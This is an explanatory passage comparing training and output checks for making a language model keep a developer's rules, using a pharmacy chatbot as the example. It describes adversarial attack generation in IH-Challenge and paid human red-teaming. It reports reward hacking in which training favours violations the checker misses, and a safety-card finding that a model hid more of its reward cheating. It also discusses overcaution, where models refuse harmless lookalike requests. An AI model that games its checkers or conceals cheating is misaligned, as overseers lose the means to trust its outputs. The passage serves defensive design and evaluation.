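This was an extreme case, but quality also fell on ordinary requests. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to general requests, dropped from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores for knowledge and mathematics fell much less. On school mathematics problems, for example, the score went from 84.3 to 83.2.

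The researchers reduced the damage by adding a reward model, which estimates how much people would like an answer. For an answer with constraint reward *V* and quality score *S*, the final reward was

- *V* + 1 if *V* is above zero and *S* is above 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above zero and *S* is 7 or less
- *V* if *V* is zero or less.

With a single constraint, a good compliant answer scores 2, a poor one scores 0.5 and a violation scores 0 however well written, a ranking that suits a hard constraint.

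With this reward, Tülu scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its original score. It reached 86.1% on IFEval but only 30% on IFBench, so it kept about a quarter of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. The paper calls the loss in instruction following slight, but that is true only on IFEval. Training ran for 1,100 steps instead of the typical 2,000 or so, and longer training might have recovered some of the loss.

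Newer models do much better on IFBench, but even the best fails about one prompt in six. In November 2026, the top score on *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, was 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9%.

Models that are strong in other areas do not always score well on instruction following. Ai2 (2026), which built IFBench, reported scores in May of 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and 54.3% to 58.6% for the leading Claude models, although Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that AI companies focus their training on coding and tool use, and that this rarely improves instruction following as a by-product. The ranking also depends on the constraints, since Opus 4.7 came second in Vasileva's test of simultaneous rules when it had enough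 tokens. The pharmacy would learn more from testing its own three rules than from either leaderboard.

### Training a model to keep the developer's rules

Model makers also train models more generally to obey the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's training data for this. The rules in the data resemble the pharmacy's and include bans on personal data, competitors and listed words. Each training task has a rule, an empty space for the user's message, and a short program that checks whether the answer broke the rule.

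A second model writes a message meant to make the model in training break the rule. It tests the message on that model, reads the checking program's verdict and revises the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that keep the rule. The attacks become harder as the model improves, so training doesn't run out of prompts that cause violations.

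Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Across 16 tests, the average share of answers that followed the higher-priority rule rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but on typical chat questions the model won 66% of comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

A model can learn to follow such rules by refusing anything that looks risky. The training data therefore includes harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. In one example, the system prompt contains a password marked as not confidential, and refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues trained one version of the model without these examples.

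| Training data | Kept the higher-priority rule | Handled harmless lookalikes correctly | Helpfulness in safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| With harmless lookalikes | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without them | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

Without the lookalikes, the model followed the rule slightly more often but became much less useful. A developer who measured only violations would have chosen this worse version. The pharmacy's model could also become less useful if training taught it to avoid all order numbers, including the customer's own.

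Training tasks don't have to resemble real use. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) built 9,544 artificial conflicts in which the system prompt and the user's message each contain an instruction to transform the other's text. In one example, the system prompt's instruction is to put the user's message between two tags, and the user's is to swap the capital and small letters in the system prompt. Software carries out both instructions to produce the preferred and rejected answers for DPO, so no human labelling is needed.

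Each model's rate is its score on tasks with a conflict divided by its score on the same kind of task without one. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks with a conflict and 90% of those without has a rate of 67%. Training raised the average rate across four tests with quite different tasks by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Average performance without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma.

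A few of the rates exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of excessive caution and suggest adding examples without conflicts. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained model.

### Training compared with enforcement

JSON provides the clearest comparison because a program can check exactly whether an output fits the required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024) announced a feature that makes a model's output match a schema, which describes the fields and the kinds of value each may contain. OpenAI had trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas, and its outputs matched them in 93% of cases on the company's benchmark, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4. Constrained decoding raised the new model's result to 100%.

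The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. After each token, it blocks every token the grammar doesn't allow next. If the schema requires one field called "value", the output can begin with an opening curly bracket. After `{"val`, another opening bracket is invalid, so the software blocks it. A grammar can also handle brackets nested to any depth, which simpler pattern matchers can't.

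Despite the guarantee, the output can fail to match the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches the token cap. The feature also didn't work with several tool calls at once. A schema controls the form of a value but can't ensure that its content is right.

The pharmacy could use such a schema to have the model fill in a form instead of writing the message. The schema would allow only the name of a template and a branch from a fixed list, and the software would build the text. The model could not put a phone number or a rival's name into the message, but customers would get only answers that the pharmacy had written in advance. Allowing order numbers would be harder, because the schema would have to list the current customer's numbers, so each customer would need a new one. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that typical schemas add a delay of up to 10 seconds the first time a developer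 uses them.

For rules in ordinary text, Guo and colleagues compared training alone with training plus an output check. For the check, they prompted the trained model to judge whether its own answer had kept the rules. They hired 127 people to attack the models on tasks from *IH-Challenge* and paid bonuses for successful attacks.

| System | Tasks | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Average attempts per task |
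|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 271 | 36.2% | 33 |
| Trained GPT-5 mini | 265 | 11.7% | 52 |
| Trained GPT-5 mini with check | 268 | 7.1% | 43 |

Training made by far the larger difference. The check seems to have helped further, but the difference between 11.7% and 7.1% is 31 tasks versus 19, which could be due to chance. On fixed sets of attacks, adding such safeguards to the trained model helped little, and some made it worse. A model that checks its own answers may also repeat its mistakes. Each task comes with a program that recognises violations, so a developer with the same rule could run it on every answer and block everything it counts as a violation.

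### Making a model forget a name

A developer may also want a model to stop giving information about a particular person, as OpenAI did for the names ChatGPT could not write. Unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested whether prompts and filters could suppress information as effectively as fine-tuning.

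On a test of 300 questions about the Harry Potter books, prompting Llama 2 7B to answer as if it had never known the books halved its familiarity score. Fine-tuning the model for 20 steps instead lowered the score more. The prompt also reduced the model's accuracy on an unrelated four-choice test of everyday reasoning from 57.7% to 18.9%, while 120 steps of fine-tuning reduced it only to 55.7%. Larger models followed the prompt better, and GPT-4 with the prompt showed less familiarity with the books than any of the fine-tuned models.

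Another test is closer to a request from a real person. The researchers used a version of Llama 2 that had learned facts about fictitious authors, and tried to make it withhold everything about a list of 2, 10 or 20 of them. The prompt had no effect. Output filters worked well, as the next table shows. The first figure in each cell is the share of questions about the listed authors for which the system withheld the answer, and the second is the share of other questions that it answered correctly.

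| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the names | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B as judge | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
| Small trained classifier | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |

The small Llama judge blocked almost everything once the list had ten names. The plain search did very well because nearly every question in the test names its author, but a description that leaves out the name would get past the search. Thaker and colleagues report that it is hard to make a model forget the listed authors through fine-tuning and keep it useful, but they couldn't compare the scores directly.

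Filters were less effective at suppressing a whole field of knowledge. On questions about dangerous biology, the best fine-tuning method cut the model's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, while a filter cut it only to 47.5%. On chemistry questions, the fine-tuning method had no effect, but the filter cut accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3%.

Later evidence is thin. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study of research ideas from people and from language models, includes a project that repeated the comparison on dangerous knowledge. There, prompting and filtering reduced conversation-quality scores from 7.99 out of 10 to about 1.9. In Thaker and colleagues' own test the scores were 6.81 and 6.48, so the damage depends heavily on how a developer sets up the safeguard. The project's own system, which divided the work between four GPT-4 sessions, including one that acted as a filter, brought accuracy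 close to the 25% expected from guessing and kept a quality score of 7.57. This suggests that an elaborate system of checks can match fine-tuning, but neither comparison tested the names of real people.

Thaker and colleagues assumed that users ask ordinary questions and don't try to trick the system. A filter leaves the information in the model, so anyone who can run the model without the filter can still get it. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove it either, since other researchers have extracted Harry Potter facts from a model trained to forget them. Fine-tuned models were also more likely to invent an answer, while prompted models tended to refuse. A refusal is better for someone like Brian Hood, who complained that ChatGPT had invented facts about him.

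### Speed, change and records

Training the rule into the model adds no step between the draft and the customer, and it can produce a natural answer where a check could only reject the draft. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the system prompt bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for its definition. The answer explains what a "picture element" is without using the banned word. A filter that blocked a draft containing "pixel" would have left the user with no definition.

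Changing a trained rule is slow. Pyatkin and colleagues prepared at least 60,000 prompts for most of their experiments, and their training runs took about a day on eight graphics processors. After retraining, the developer also has to test the new model on everything else it does. Updating the matcher is faster. If the pharmacy's rival changes its name, the developer can add the new name in a few minutes and test it the same day.

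Developers can quickly change even a checker that reads for meaning. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two publicly downloadable models that label text according to a written policy the developer supplies. Changing the policy requires no training, but the developer still has to measure recall and false alarms for the new wording.

Checking each output also lets the pharmacy log which rule each blocked reply broke, and another programmer can read the matcher's code. A fine-tuned model doesn't store the rule in any single place, so the developer has to test the model to find out whether it follows the rule.

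### Why the two methods work best together

Suppose the pharmacy's model drafts 100,000 replies. Without training on the rules, it breaks a rule in 2% of them, and training cuts that rate to 0.2%. A checker flags 95% of the replies that break a rule and 0.5% of those that don't, and the software withholds every flagged reply.

| Method | Violations in drafts | Violations released | Compliant replies blocked | All replies withheld |
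|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Check alone | 2,000 | 100 | 490 | 2,390 |
| Training alone | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, recall still 95% | 200 | 10 | 499 | 689 |
| Both, recall falls to 70% | 200 | 60 | 499 | 639 |

Training alone prevents nine in ten violations, but the check alone releases half as many as training alone does. Adding training to the check reduces the number of withheld replies from 2,390 to 689, because the model now gives the customer a compliant answer in most of those cases. Most of the remaining 689 are false alarms, which training does not reduce. The table leaves out harmless requests that the trained model refuses. If training led the model to refuse 0.5% of harmless requests, about 500 more customers would get no answer.

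Training can lower the checker's recall by removing the violations that the checker recognises and leaving those it misses. The check alone misses 100 of the original 2,000 violations. If all 100 are among the 200 that remain after training, the checker catches only half of those 200. The combined system then releases 100 violations, as many as the check alone, although it withholds fewer replies.

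This is most likely when the same checker supplies the reward. Suppose the name matcher misses "Marlow Helth". A reply with that spelling gets the full reward, so training can make the misspelling more common while the matcher's count of violations falls to zero. Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating for reward became 61% less frequent, while the share of such cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The developer therefore needs to test the trained model with a separate checker or human reviewers, and measure the live checker's recall again on the violations that remain.

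### The choice for each of the pharmacy's rules

The pharmacy enforces the length limit with the character count and does no training. The count catches every message over the limit and raises no false alarms, so training can't reduce the number of long messages that reach customers. A method such as LARFT, adapted to upper limits, could only reduce second calls. In the earlier example, the lower limit in the prompt had already cut these to 150 in 10,000 replies, which is too few to justify a training run and the tests that follow it.

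The matcher enforces the ban on Marlow Health, again without training. It finds every form of the name that the rule covers, and its list of forms is easy to extend. A second call to the model can usually turn a blocked draft into a useful reply. If the pharmacy ran its own model, it could add backtracking, which worked well in the Taboo study. Training would make sense only if many customers asked about rivals and the rewritten replies were often poor.

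Personal data is the one rule for which training could prevent violations that the checks miss. Before training, the developer takes a simpler step and removes any personal data that replies never need from the model's input. The assistant can write "We will deliver to the address on your account" without having the address, and it can't copy a date of birth it never received. The developer also compares how several models handle requests for other people's data, because model makers already train their models to follow the system prompt, with widely differing results.

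The best next improvement depends on which errors remain. In the previous section's example, the checker flagged 150 of 10,000 drafts, 100 of them false alarms, and about three violations reached customers. Among the customers whose drafts were flagged, even perfectly training the model would help only the 50 whose drafts broke the rule. Fine-tuning the detector on the pharmacy's own messages could help the other 100, so the developer does that first.

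If violations still reach customers in the tests, the developer also fine-tunes the assistant. The training data contains invented customer records and requests likely to make the model reveal them. It also contains similar requests that the model should answer, such as questions about the customer's own order or the address of the Marlow Road branch. The checks stay in place after training. People who had no part in building the reward read the test replies.
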